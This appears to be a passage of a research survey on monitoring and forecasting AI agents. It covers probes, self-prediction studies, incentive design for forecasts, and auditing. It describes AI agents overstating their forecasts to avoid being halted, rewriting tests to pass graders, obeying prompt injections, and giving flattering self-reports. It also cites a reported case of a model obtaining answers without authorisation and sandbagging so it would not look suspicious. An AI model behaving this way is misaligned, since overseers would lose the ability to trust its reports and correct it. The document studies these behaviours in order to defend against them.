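What a probe learns depends strongly on which examples without the behaviour are in its training data. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, trained probes on prompt injections against Qwen2.5-7B. When the training data included tasks with no attack, the probe learned to recognise attacks. It separated attacked from clean tasks perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting whether an attacked agent would obey the injection was only 0.67. A logistic probe trained only on attacked tasks reached 0.85, the same as a text classifier.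 It worked up to two reading points before the unsafe call. This is a short lookahead for an agent, because the model chose only one action in each of these replayed cases.

Jia and colleagues made the strictest comparison, between runs with identical histories up to the injection. During the first fifth of the reasoning, their probes did no better than word-based classifiers in any of five settings. When the agent had only just read the injection, both methods reached AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80, below the limit of 0.83 to 0.99 estimated from reruns, so the outcome was more predictable than either method could detect.

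The range may be short partly because plans do not stay in the hidden states for long. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured the trace that a written plan leaves in an agent's hidden states in ALFWorld, the household simulation. The trace was about a quarter as strong at the second action after the plan as at the first. The plan's text is still in the history, so the agent can reread it when needed, and a text monitor can read it too.

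These results give an overseer little reason to trust a ten-step forecast of whether the coding agent will edit a test file, although none of the experiments tested such a forecast. They used open-weight models, mostly with about 30 billion parameters or fewer, in simulated environments. It is still unknown how well probes work on frontier agents, or on ordinary work without an attacker or a planted conflict. A direct test would restart an agent from many points in long runs, compare probes with reruns and text classifiers at predicting one, three and ten actions ahead, and score them only on runs that share the same history.

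## Asking the agent what it will do

An overseer can also ask an agent about its own behaviour. The question can be about its response to a single prompt, such as which command the coding agent would run first after seeing a particular failing test, or about a rate across many situations, such as how often it would edit the test file in 100 similar tasks. With training, models become fairly good at predicting simple features of their response to one prompt. When they estimate rates, their answers mostly describe AI assistants in general and tend to be flattering.

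Predictions of how often the agent will do something would be more valuable to an overseer, because measuring those rates directly takes far more runs and some of the most important situations are hard to stage.

### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the experiment that much later work builds on. They gave models hypothetical prompts and asked for a property of the answer they would give, such as its second character, instead of the answer. They fine-tuned each model on records of its real answers, then fine-tuned a different model on the same records. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same records, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time.

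If the predictions came only from the records, the two models should have done about equally well. Llama did better, so Binder and colleagues infer that it used information the records did not contain, which they call privileged access. They also changed a trained model's behaviour with more fine-tuning. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, whereas predictions from a memorised description would not have changed.

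The proposed explanation is self-simulation, in which the network internally works out the answer it would give, then identifies the property it was asked about. This would work best for short answers, and the models did fail to predict properties of long responses. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

### Does the advantage show privileged access?

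Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and design, so GPT-4o may be a poor predictor of Llama. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a fair test needs a second model that closely resembles the first. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. They asked each model questions about grammar and word choice, such as which of two sentences is better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities that each model assigned to the sentences or words.

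A model with privileged access should describe its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, with no extra improvement when the two were the same model. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because none of the 21 models was trained to predict itself and the questions were only about language. But if a model predicts itself better than a dissimilar model does, that is weak evidence of privileged access.

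Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access, but they don't count it as introspection in the strong sense, which would also require internal representations *about* the model's own states. The distinction matters little to an overseer, who can use an accurate forecast either way. But a model that answers immediately can't internally simulate a 40-step coding task, let alone average over hundreds of them.

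Singh and colleagues also show that a self-report can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. In one earlier study, models predicted whether their internal states favoured a remembered fact or a contradictory claim in the prompt. Simple classifiers given only the basic word representations of two names from the prompt did at least as well. On one version of the task for Llama 3 70B, the classifiers were 50% accurate and the model itself was 46% accurate. Self-predictions should therefore be tested against an outside predictor, as forecasts of success should.

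### Nine evaluations with the self removed

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) is the most thorough test of stated rates and used nine evaluations. Five covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking (here, choosing an answer the model believed was wrong because it earned more points). The other four put the model in the role of an agent and measured misuse of tools under pressure, policy violations by an airline's customer-service agent, how often that agent handed customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail in a simulated company.

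The study had twelve model entries: six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, with and without reasoning. The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. For sycophancy, the conditions were academic subjects, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed.

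They then asked each model how often it would do this in 100 such situations and correlated its answers with its measured rates. Answers that never varied scored 0. For example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its answers didn't show where it was most sycophantic.

The controls replaced the model's predictions about itself with alternatives. In the generic-agent control, the model got the same information but was asked to predict what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Other controls used other models' answers about themselves, a separate analyst model, or other models' measured behaviour.

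| Who or what makes the prediction | Information supplied | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | Exact test items | +0.24 |
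| The model, about AI agents in general | Exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | Exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No answers from any model | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped, but asking about the model itself worked about as well as asking the generic question, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is not statistically significant. A correlation of +0.24 is also low, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in rates.

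The +0.35 benefits from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A more direct comparison is between each model's answers and every model's behaviour. On average, the answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Self-knowledge can only help if models behave differently from one another. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measured variation in factual knowledge was specific to one model, compared with about 97% for airline policy violations. On the airline evaluation, other models' behaviour did not usefully predict a model's own (−0.09), so self-knowledge had plenty of room to improve predictions. The models' predictions about themselves still reached only +0.11 with the exact items. This is weak evidence because each model had only seven conditions and saw only the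 start of each conversation.

Demographic bias also varied strongly between models, but it is a cleaner case because each item was a single question that the predictor could read in full. The personal and generic questions both had a correlation of +0.26.

After the researchers statistically removed what other models' behaviour could predict, the item-based self-predictions still correlated weakly (+0.12) with the model's behaviour. This could be self-knowledge, or it could be general insight into the items beyond what the other models' average behaviour captures.

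### Flattering answers and the effect of scale

Models answer differently when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they gave lower rates for themselves, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact items. For factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves. They are also usually overconfident about finishing tasks, which is another error in their own favor. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between personal and generic answers after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance.

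In the tool-misuse evaluation, every model predicted in every condition that it would never misbehave. The actual rates were 42 percentage points higher on average. More precise questions could also lower the predicted rate. When the question specified that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average answer fell from 75% to 0%.

One reason may be that agents treat "would you" as a question about policy, so they give a reasonable answer such as "I would not" even when it is a poor estimate of frequency. In a test of different wordings, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question asked the agent about itself, compared with 49% when the same question asked about AI agents in general.

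The generic question removes much of the downward bias, but it isn't always more accurate. When only a description was given, generic answers differed from the real rate by 27 points on average and first-person answers by 25. On reward hacking, first-person answers were 2 points too low on average, while generic answers were 31 points too high. So an overseer can't correct a model's first-person answer just by replacing it with the generic one.

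Frontier models showed no detectable improvement in self-knowledge over smaller ones. On four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for plain self-reports was 0.02 higher for frontier models, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest gain is possible. With the exact items, frontier models scored +0.36 and smaller ones +0.32, but frontier models did no better when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general.

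### Training for one prompt doesn't teach rates

Self-reports might be poor because ordinary training never rewards accurate ones. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with four models and 30,000 examples. Each example contained a prompt and a question about a property of the model's next response, such as its second word. They then tested the models on new kinds of prompts and on the earlier questions about rates.

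| Model | Correct predictions about one response | Correlation for stated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 38% to 43% of the time in the middle column. The training therefore worked well for single responses but barely improved stated rates.

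Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation but have not tested it. A network already computes much of its response while reading a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. No single computation of this kind contains a rate across many situations, so training can teach the rate only as a separate fact, like the population of a city.

### Why training on a record creates a fixed-point problem

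A developer could train the agent directly on its measured rates. But the same weights produce the agent's answers and its actions, so teaching it to describe its behaviour can also change that behaviour.

Take an invented example in which the coding agent edits the test file in 20% of tasks:

1. The developer measures the 20% rate in a large number of runs.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the agent to answer "20 in 100".
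3. The same fine-tuning happens to make the agent more careful with tests, so its real rate falls to 12%.
4. The agent still answers "20 in 100", which was true of the earlier version.

If the developer scores this answer against the original record, it looks perfect. The error becomes visible only when somebody measures the new agent.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their tendency to say yes. They measured this tendency as how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The table shows correlations between predicted and measured tendencies on 40 categories of questions that were not in the training data.

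| Model | Before training | After training, compared with new behaviour | After training, compared with earlier behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, which also changed. The paper concludes that the trained Llama's predictions partly describe how it behaved before training, but the correlations in the paper's table don't support this. Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, and only Qwen shows the opposite pattern. A high correlation also doesn't rule out outdated predictions. If every rate fell by 27 points and the agent kept giving the old numbers, the correlation would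 still be perfect.

Among other behaviours, the training improved self-reports about demographic bias for all four models, by 0.04 to 0.41, but did not consistently improve those about sycophancy or factual knowledge. Part of the gain came from the models becoming more typical. After the training, the behaviour of three of them was also easier to predict from that of other models.

### Would repeated rounds settle?

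The developer could measure the new rate and train again. Suppose each round starts from the original model and teaches the agent to state the latest measured rate $r$ exactly. Let $F(r)$ be the agent's real rate after that training. Its statement is accurate only at a fixed point, where

$$F(r) = r.$$

If $F$ changes smoothly, it has at least one fixed point, because rates stay between 0% and 100%. But repeated rounds don't necessarily reach one. In an invented example, one agent follows $F(r) = 8 + 0.2r$ and another follows $F(r) = 32 - r$, with rates in percent. Both start at 20% and drop to 12% after the first round.

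| Round | First agent says | First agent does | Second agent says | Second agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 10.4% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 10.1% | 20% | 12% |

The first agent settles at 10%. The second agent's behavior moves in the opposite direction from its statement, so it alternates between 12% and 20% forever, although a statement of 16% would be accurate. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the remaining error by the slope of $F$. The process settles if the slope is between −1 and 1, and the error grows if the slope is steeper. The slope is 0.2 for the first agent and −1 for the second.

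Real agents have many behaviours, and training on one rate can change another, so all the rates would have to stabilise at the same time. Measurement error also limits the precision. With 400 runs, an estimate of a 10% rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

We don't know which pattern real models would follow, because Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round. The small changes in Gemma and DeepSeek are encouraging, but they don't show the slope. A developer should also check what behaviour the agent settles into. An agent that edits tests in 40% of tasks and says so is perfectly accurate, and training could produce that accuracy by changing the agent's behaviour to match its description.

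It may be better to keep the labels up to date during training. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) argues for this while training models to report internal quantities, such as which specialised subnetworks they used for a particular word. Once the weights change, earlier labels may describe a state that no longer exists, so the model can only learn to guess them from the text. The developer can immediately calculate a fresh label for an internal quantity from the current model, but each fresh label for a 2% rate of test editing would require hundreds of runs.

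A developer can also train a separate copy of the agent to make the forecasts and leave the acting agent unchanged, as Levy and colleagues did to predict the results of reruns. This avoids the fixed-point problem until the developer next updates the agent.

### Which self-predictions hold up

Some models can predict features of their own responses without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested ten models on four tasks, including predicting a particular word of their next response and identifying which of several prompts had produced a given response. The models had to answer without reasoning first. On average, they predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). However, the comparison did not control for how similar the models were, so it is open to the same objection as the experiment with Llama and GPT-4o.

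A result with GPT-5.2 is more relevant to an overseer. Naphade and colleagues gave it difficult ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were much closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. GPT-5.2 may have had some access to its future decision, or the question may have prompted a more careful answer. A generic-agent control could help separate these explanations. Each prediction concerned a single dilemma rather than a general rate.

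Models can also describe some habits they learned in training. Song and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then state that their code was insecure. Singh and colleagues describe a related experiment in which models learned to give randomly chosen weights to features in a classification problem, then reported the weights accurately. These are the best counterexamples to the idea that models know nothing specific about their own general behaviour. But the researchers trained these habits in deliberately, and describing one of them is probably easier than estimating how often an ordinary agent edits tests.

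Studies of introspective awareness test a different ability, noticing an internal state as it occurs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns representing concepts to the internal states of Claude models. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. They could also sometimes tell whether they had intended a word that Lindsey had placed in their response. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

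Simpler mechanisms could explain part of this success. When Singh and colleagues used an unusual prompt to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported that somebody had altered their internal states. The models may have detected something odd without identifying it.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer and 37.7% when they made it a few layers later. Even in a network with random weights, a simple probe could locate the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The change evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so finding it doesn't show that a model can inspect the rest of its processing. None of these experiments tests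 whether a model can predict its later actions.

The best-supported self-predictions are therefore about short responses to a known prompt, which an overseer can usually check by running the agent once. To estimate how often an agent does something, even a few runs are better than asking it. Plain self-reports in *Strangers to Themselves* missed the measured rate by 25 percentage points on average. An estimate from only three runs has an average error of at most 25 points, whatever the true rate.

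If the overseer can't stage the real situation, measuring similar models is usually the next best option, although it failed on airline policy violations. Substitute scenarios sometimes work too. Behaviour in scenarios written from a short description correlated with real behaviour at only +0.14 across all nine evaluations, but at +0.56 for blackmail and the other harmful acts in the simulated company. The correlation for those harmful acts fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer also saw the real prompts, because the new scenarios copied the format but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave.

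## How training pressure reaches a prediction channel

A test of a prediction channel applies only to the version of the agent that produced the test runs. The next training update can make the channel less accurate even if wrong forecasts don't increase the agent's reward. If they do, the damage is likely to be worse, because training then pushes the errors in one direction. The table lists four ways training pressure can reach the channel, using the coding agent from the first section as an example.

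| Route | What training does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Training on the task changes the internal states that a head reads | The head's 0.60 no longer means a 60% chance |
| Shared loss | The head's own training signal changes the model | Adding the head alters how the agent writes code |
| Consequences | The agent earns more when its forecast avoids some response | The overseer halts runs with low forecasts, so the agent forecasts high |
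| Gamed labels | The agent learns to satisfy the grader without doing the task | The head correctly predicts that a rewritten test will pass |

### Drift and refitting

A simple success head computes $f = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$ from the hidden state $h$. If an update to the agent changes that state to $h + \delta$ while the head keeps its old weights, the input to $\sigma$ changes by $w^\top\delta$. If this change is −1 for every run, a forecast of 0.60 becomes 0.36 and a forecast of 0.90 becomes 0.77. The runs stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, and the developer can fix the head by adjusting $b$. If the change differs from run to run, the order changes and the whole head needs refitting.

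An agent's hidden states can drift, and so can its outputs. In Hathidara's agents, for example, token entropy lost its predictive power. The correct forecast also changes as the agent improves.

Refitting a head takes many fresh runs of the updated agent, but a smaller sample can show whether refitting is necessary. With 400 fresh runs and a success rate of 60%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A gap of more than 5 points between the average forecast and the measured rate therefore probably means the head is out of date. It takes many more runs to check whether the head still correctly ranks attempts at the same task. The agent changes constantly during training, so even a regularly refitted head is always slightly out of date.

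### What a stop-gradient blocks

If the developer trains the head and the agent together, the total loss is

$$L(\theta, \phi) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell\bigl(f_\phi(h_\theta),\, y\bigr),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights, $\phi$ for the head's, and $\lambda$ for the weight on the forecast loss $\ell$. The hidden state depends on $\theta$, so the forecast loss changes the agent too. This may make the states more informative. It may also change the agent's actions, because the layers that choose them read the same states.

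The outcome $y$ is a fixed, recorded number in this calculation, so the forecast loss does not reward the agent for making outcomes easier to predict, and any change in its behaviour is a side effect. A reward for accurate forecasts does create that incentive, and can teach an agent to fail on purpose.

A stop-gradient removes the side effect by treating $h_\theta$ as a constant in the forecast loss. The head can then use only the information the states already contain, which can make it much less accurate, as with the frozen-model head that Levy and colleagues tested.

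The stop-gradient only blocks gradients that would flow from the head back into the agent. Reinforcement learning uses the value of the reward but not its derivative, so if the developer includes the head's reading in the reward, training still changes the agent. Penalising a model for what a monitor reads can make the reading less reliable. Using a reading as a baseline can also distort training, which is why POISE takes each baseline from another run.

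### Halting runs with low forecasts

Suppose the coding agent states its forecast $f$ at step 10. The overseer halts every run with a forecast below 0.5, and halted runs earn 0. Finished runs earn the RLCR reward $y - (f-y)^2$, which is success $y$ minus the Brier penalty.

An agent with a 40% chance of success that says so earns nothing. If it reports 0.5 instead, the run continues. A success then earns $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and a failure earns −0.25, so with a chance of success $p$ the agent expects

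$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

At $p = 0.4$ this is 0.15. Every agent with $p$ between 0.25 and 0.5 gains by overstating its chance. Above 0.5, honesty is still best, and below 0.25, the agent does better by letting the overseer halt the run.

If the true chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overseer halts a quarter of the runs instead of half. Another quarter get a forecast of exactly 0.5 but succeed only 37.5% of the time. An overseer would notice this from the finished runs, but recalibration can't fully fix it, because runs with a 26% and a 49% chance of success now have the same forecast.

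Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. With a threshold of $t$, an agent that reports exactly $t$ expects

$$p^2 - (t-p)^2 = t\,(2p - t),$$

which is positive whenever $p > t/2$. To halt every run with a chance below 50%, the overseer would have to demand a forecast of 100%. Every agent above 50% would then report 100%. The overseer would halt the right runs but learn nothing about how the others differ.

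### Paying for the agent's stake in the decision

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier analyses forecasters who care what happens as a result of their forecasts. In the paper's example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will move it to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

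The solution is for the mayor to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The mayor has to know the size of the forecaster's stake but doesn't have to announce the decision policy in advance. If the mayor knows each possible gain only to within a range of width $\delta$, the forecaster can still gain at most $2\delta$ by lying.

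The theorem doesn't apply directly to halting, because nobody finds out whether a halted run would have succeeded, whereas the mayor finds out whether it rained wherever the ceremony took place. Giving every halted run the same score works in the halting example. If that score is 0.25, an agent with a 40% chance of success gets 0.25 for an honest forecast and expects 0.15 if it claims 50% to avoid being halted. Agents with a chance above 50% still expect more than 0.25 from continuing.

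The flat reward also encourages an agent to give up, because it receives 0.25 whether its chance of success is 0% or 49% and has no reason to make progress unless it expects to get above 50%. Every forecast below 0.5 gets the same reward, so the low forecasts also contain no reliable information.

Boutilier also considers keeping the policy secret and concludes that this weakens the incentive to lie without removing it. Suppose the overseer draws a new threshold between 0 and 1 at random for each run. A forecast of $f$ then meets the threshold with probability $f$, and the expected reward is $f \times f(2p - f)$. This is highest at $f = 4p/3$ (or at 1, if $p$ is above 0.75). An agent with a 30% chance would report 40%, which is closer to the true chance than the 50% it would report under the fixed threshold but still a third too high.

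### Continuing a random share of runs

Another body of theory concerns decisions that determine which forecasts anyone can check. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager choosing between two developers. A market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays for improving a forecast, but only for the developer who gets the job. Since the expert thinks the forecast for B is already correct, the expert can earn money only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore lowers the market's forecast for B to below 70%, and the manager hires the worse developer.

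Chen and colleagues show that an expert can have a strict incentive to forecast honestly only if every available action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The payment must also vary inversely with that chance. In the simplest version, the manager divides the score by the probability $d$ of the action taken. Since that action is taken with probability $d$, the two factors cancel in the expected payment, and the expert can't gain by changing the decision.

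In the halting example, the overseer could continue 10% of the runs with forecasts below 0.5, chosen at random. This alone barely changes the incentive. An agent would still gain by claiming 50% if its true chance were above about 26%, compared with 25% before. The overseer must also multiply the entire reward of those continued runs by 10. If $d(f)$ is the probability that a run with forecast $f$ continues, the expected reward is

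$$d(f) \times \frac{p^2 - (f-p)^2}{d(f)} = p^2 - (f-p)^2,$$

which is the same as if the overseer never halted anything. An honest forecast is optimal again, including below 0.5.

The main cost is noise. The table shows the rewards for an honest agent with a 30% chance of success.

| Share of low-forecast runs continued | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Average reward | Standard deviation |
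|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 5.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 51 | −9 | 0.09 | 2.9 |

The developer needs about 11 times as many runs at 10%, and about 110 times as many at 1%, to measure the average reward equally well. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for markets, where the decision maker's possible loss grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Training methods that cap large rewards would also undo part of the correction.

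The overseer loses only 10% of the computation that halting would have saved. But if the overseer halts runs to prevent harm, letting one in ten suspect runs continue may be unacceptable outside a sandbox.

Chen and colleagues assume that the forecaster has no stake in which action the decision maker takes. The correction works for the coding agent only because the developer sets the reward for success and can rescale it along with the Brier penalty. If the developer rescaled only the penalty, every agent with a chance of success between about 14% and 50% would gain by claiming 50%. Rescaling also can't cancel an interest in continuing that doesn't come from the reward.

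A simpler method is to pick some runs in advance, never halt them, and train the agent only on those. The halting rule then has no effect on the runs used in training, so the rewards don't need rescaling, but the other runs contribute nothing to training. A developer who can accept the consequences of never halting a run during training could switch halting off until deployment.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

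A forecast can affect the result even if the overseer never acts on it. If the agent writes "20% chance of success" at step 10 and later reads this in its own history, it may try less hard. Researchers call such forecasts performative, and work by Chan and by Oesterheld and colleagues shows that proper scoring rules no longer guarantee that they are honest. Asking for the forecast in a copy of the run that is then discarded avoids the problem.

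*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes competition between forecasters as a remedy. In a zero-sum contest, each forecaster receives its own score minus its rival's. With Brier scores, a forecaster who reports $f$ against a rival who reports $g$ expects

$$(g-p)^2 - (f-p)^2.$$

Zero-sum training cancels the term $p(1-p)$, which gives forecasters an incentive to make outcomes more predictable. If both forecasters know $p$ and report it, neither gains by changing $p$. In a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to manipulate outcomes, even when the environment rewarded manipulation. Zero-sum training also stopped manipulation in models that had already learned it, and did so faster and more completely than just removing the incentive.

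An agent forecasting its own success is a harder case, because the rival predictor has no access to the agent's plans. Suppose the rival gives the coding agent an 80% chance of success, and the agent then decides to fail and forecasts 0%. The agent earns $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for forecasting better than the rival. The contest would discourage deliberate failure only if the rival could predict it.

### Agents that track what the grader wants

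Keeping the halting rule out of training removes the direct incentive to overstate, but the agent may still overstate if it has learned a general habit of finding out what its evaluators reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this habit in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

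They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
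|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it increased the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 points.

Højmark and colleagues count a monitor used after deployment as a grader. By that definition, an agent might overstate its chances if it learned from documentation that low forecasts lead to halting, even if no run was halted during training. However, the experiments didn't test forecasts, and the trend in o3 varied in strength between evaluations. Models with safety training may also behave differently.

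Højmark and colleagues also cite an incident from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that adjusts its results to what a checker expects could adjust its forecasts in the same way, and reading its reasoning might not reveal this. On targeted tests, the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned graders in only 30–32%.

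### Labels that the agent has gamed

A success head learns to predict whatever its labels record. Suppose that of 100 coding runs that look alike at step 10, 50 go on to repair the library, 30 leave it broken but pass by rewriting the test, and 20 fail outright. A head trained on the grader's verdicts will learn to forecast a 0.80 probability of passing. That forecast is perfectly calibrated for the verdict but 30 percentage points too high for a working repair.

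The channel's scores improve as the cheating spreads. If the agent had failed those 30 runs instead of cheating, half of all runs would have passed and the best achievable Brier score at step 10 would have been 0.25. With the cheating, it is 0.16, and if every run passed, it would be 0. An overseer watching only forecast accuracy would think the monitor was improving. The same applies to stated forecasts, because an agent rewarded for matching the grader's verdict learns to predict that verdict.

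How much this matters depends on the model. The security company Gray Swan tracks how often agents bypass the rules to get a higher score. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate across 25 test scenarios in December 2026 was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. For the models that cheat least, verdicts may be nearly as good as true outcomes on similar tasks, but for those that cheat most, a head trained on verdicts could be useless.

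Measured cheating rates can also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses a language model to search complete runs for such actions and treats the results as lower bounds, because the model may miss some. NIST, the US standards agency, used a transcript-review tool to find successful cheating in past evaluations and had people confirm each case. It also warns that it may have missed others.

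### A second head trained on audited outcomes

An overseer could audit some of the runs more thoroughly, for example with hidden tests and a human reviewer, and train another head on the results. Let $v$ be the grader's verdict and $s$ the audited result. If every real success also passes the grader, then

$$\Pr(v = 1 \mid h) - \Pr(s = 1 \mid h) = \Pr(v = 1,\, s = 0 \mid h).$$

The gap between the two heads' outputs is the predicted chance that the run will pass without the agent having done the task. In the coding example it is $0.80 - 0.50 = 0.30$. A large gap warns the overseer before the run ends, and neither head has to predict what form the cheating will take.

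This design needs testing and has some predictable weaknesses. If each head can be wrong by 0.10, the gap between them can be wrong by 0.20, so it won't reveal cheating that happens in 1% of runs unless the risk is concentrated in a few recognisable runs. Examples of cheating are also scarce for well-behaved models. Finding 100 by random audit takes about 200 audits if the model cheats in 50.9% of runs and about 12,500 if it cheats in 0.8%.

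The overseer can find examples of cheating faster by auditing suspicious runs more often. To keep the labels representative, it should weight each audited run by the inverse of its chance of being audited, the same correction that Chen and colleagues apply to decisions. The overseer must still audit a few runs that look innocent, or the second head will never learn about cheating that looks like ordinary work.

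The audits can miss cheating. If they catch only 20 of the 30 cheating runs, the second head learns to forecast 0.60 and the gap shrinks to 0.20. Both heads also read the same hidden states, so drift can affect them together. The overseer should use the gap only to choose runs for review, never as part of the agent's reward.

### A separate adapter for reports

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can switch on and off. It gives a report-writing channel the same protection that a stop-gradient gives a head. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to review a model's own answers. The adapter is off while the model answers. The system then switches it on and adds a prompt, such as a request for an honest review, and the model writes a review ending in a pass or fail verdict. The review never enters the conversation history,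 so training the adapter can't affect the model's ordinary behaviour.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One flaw was a preference for answers that mention country populations. Half of the test answers exploited a flaw.

| Reviewer | Exploits detected | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
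|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without an adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| With the adapter, recomputing the states | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| With the adapter, reading the original states | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The 0% is a weak baseline because the model had been trained to deny the exploits. Ordinary Llama is a better comparison, though it had no training as a reviewer. The adapter's reviews often named the specific invented flaw, which no outsider could have known about. This is good evidence that the adapter used knowledge stored in the model.

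The last two rows differ in which internal states the adapter uses. In the more accurate version, the adapter is active while the model rereads the whole conversation, which changes the states it works from. The other version uses the states that produced the answer. When Dietz and colleagues trained this version on the exploiting model's own answers, its accuracy was 87.3%, but it wrongly failed 22% of the clean answers. The best reviewer is therefore closer to a fine-tuned copy reading the transcript than to a direct readout of the acting model's states.

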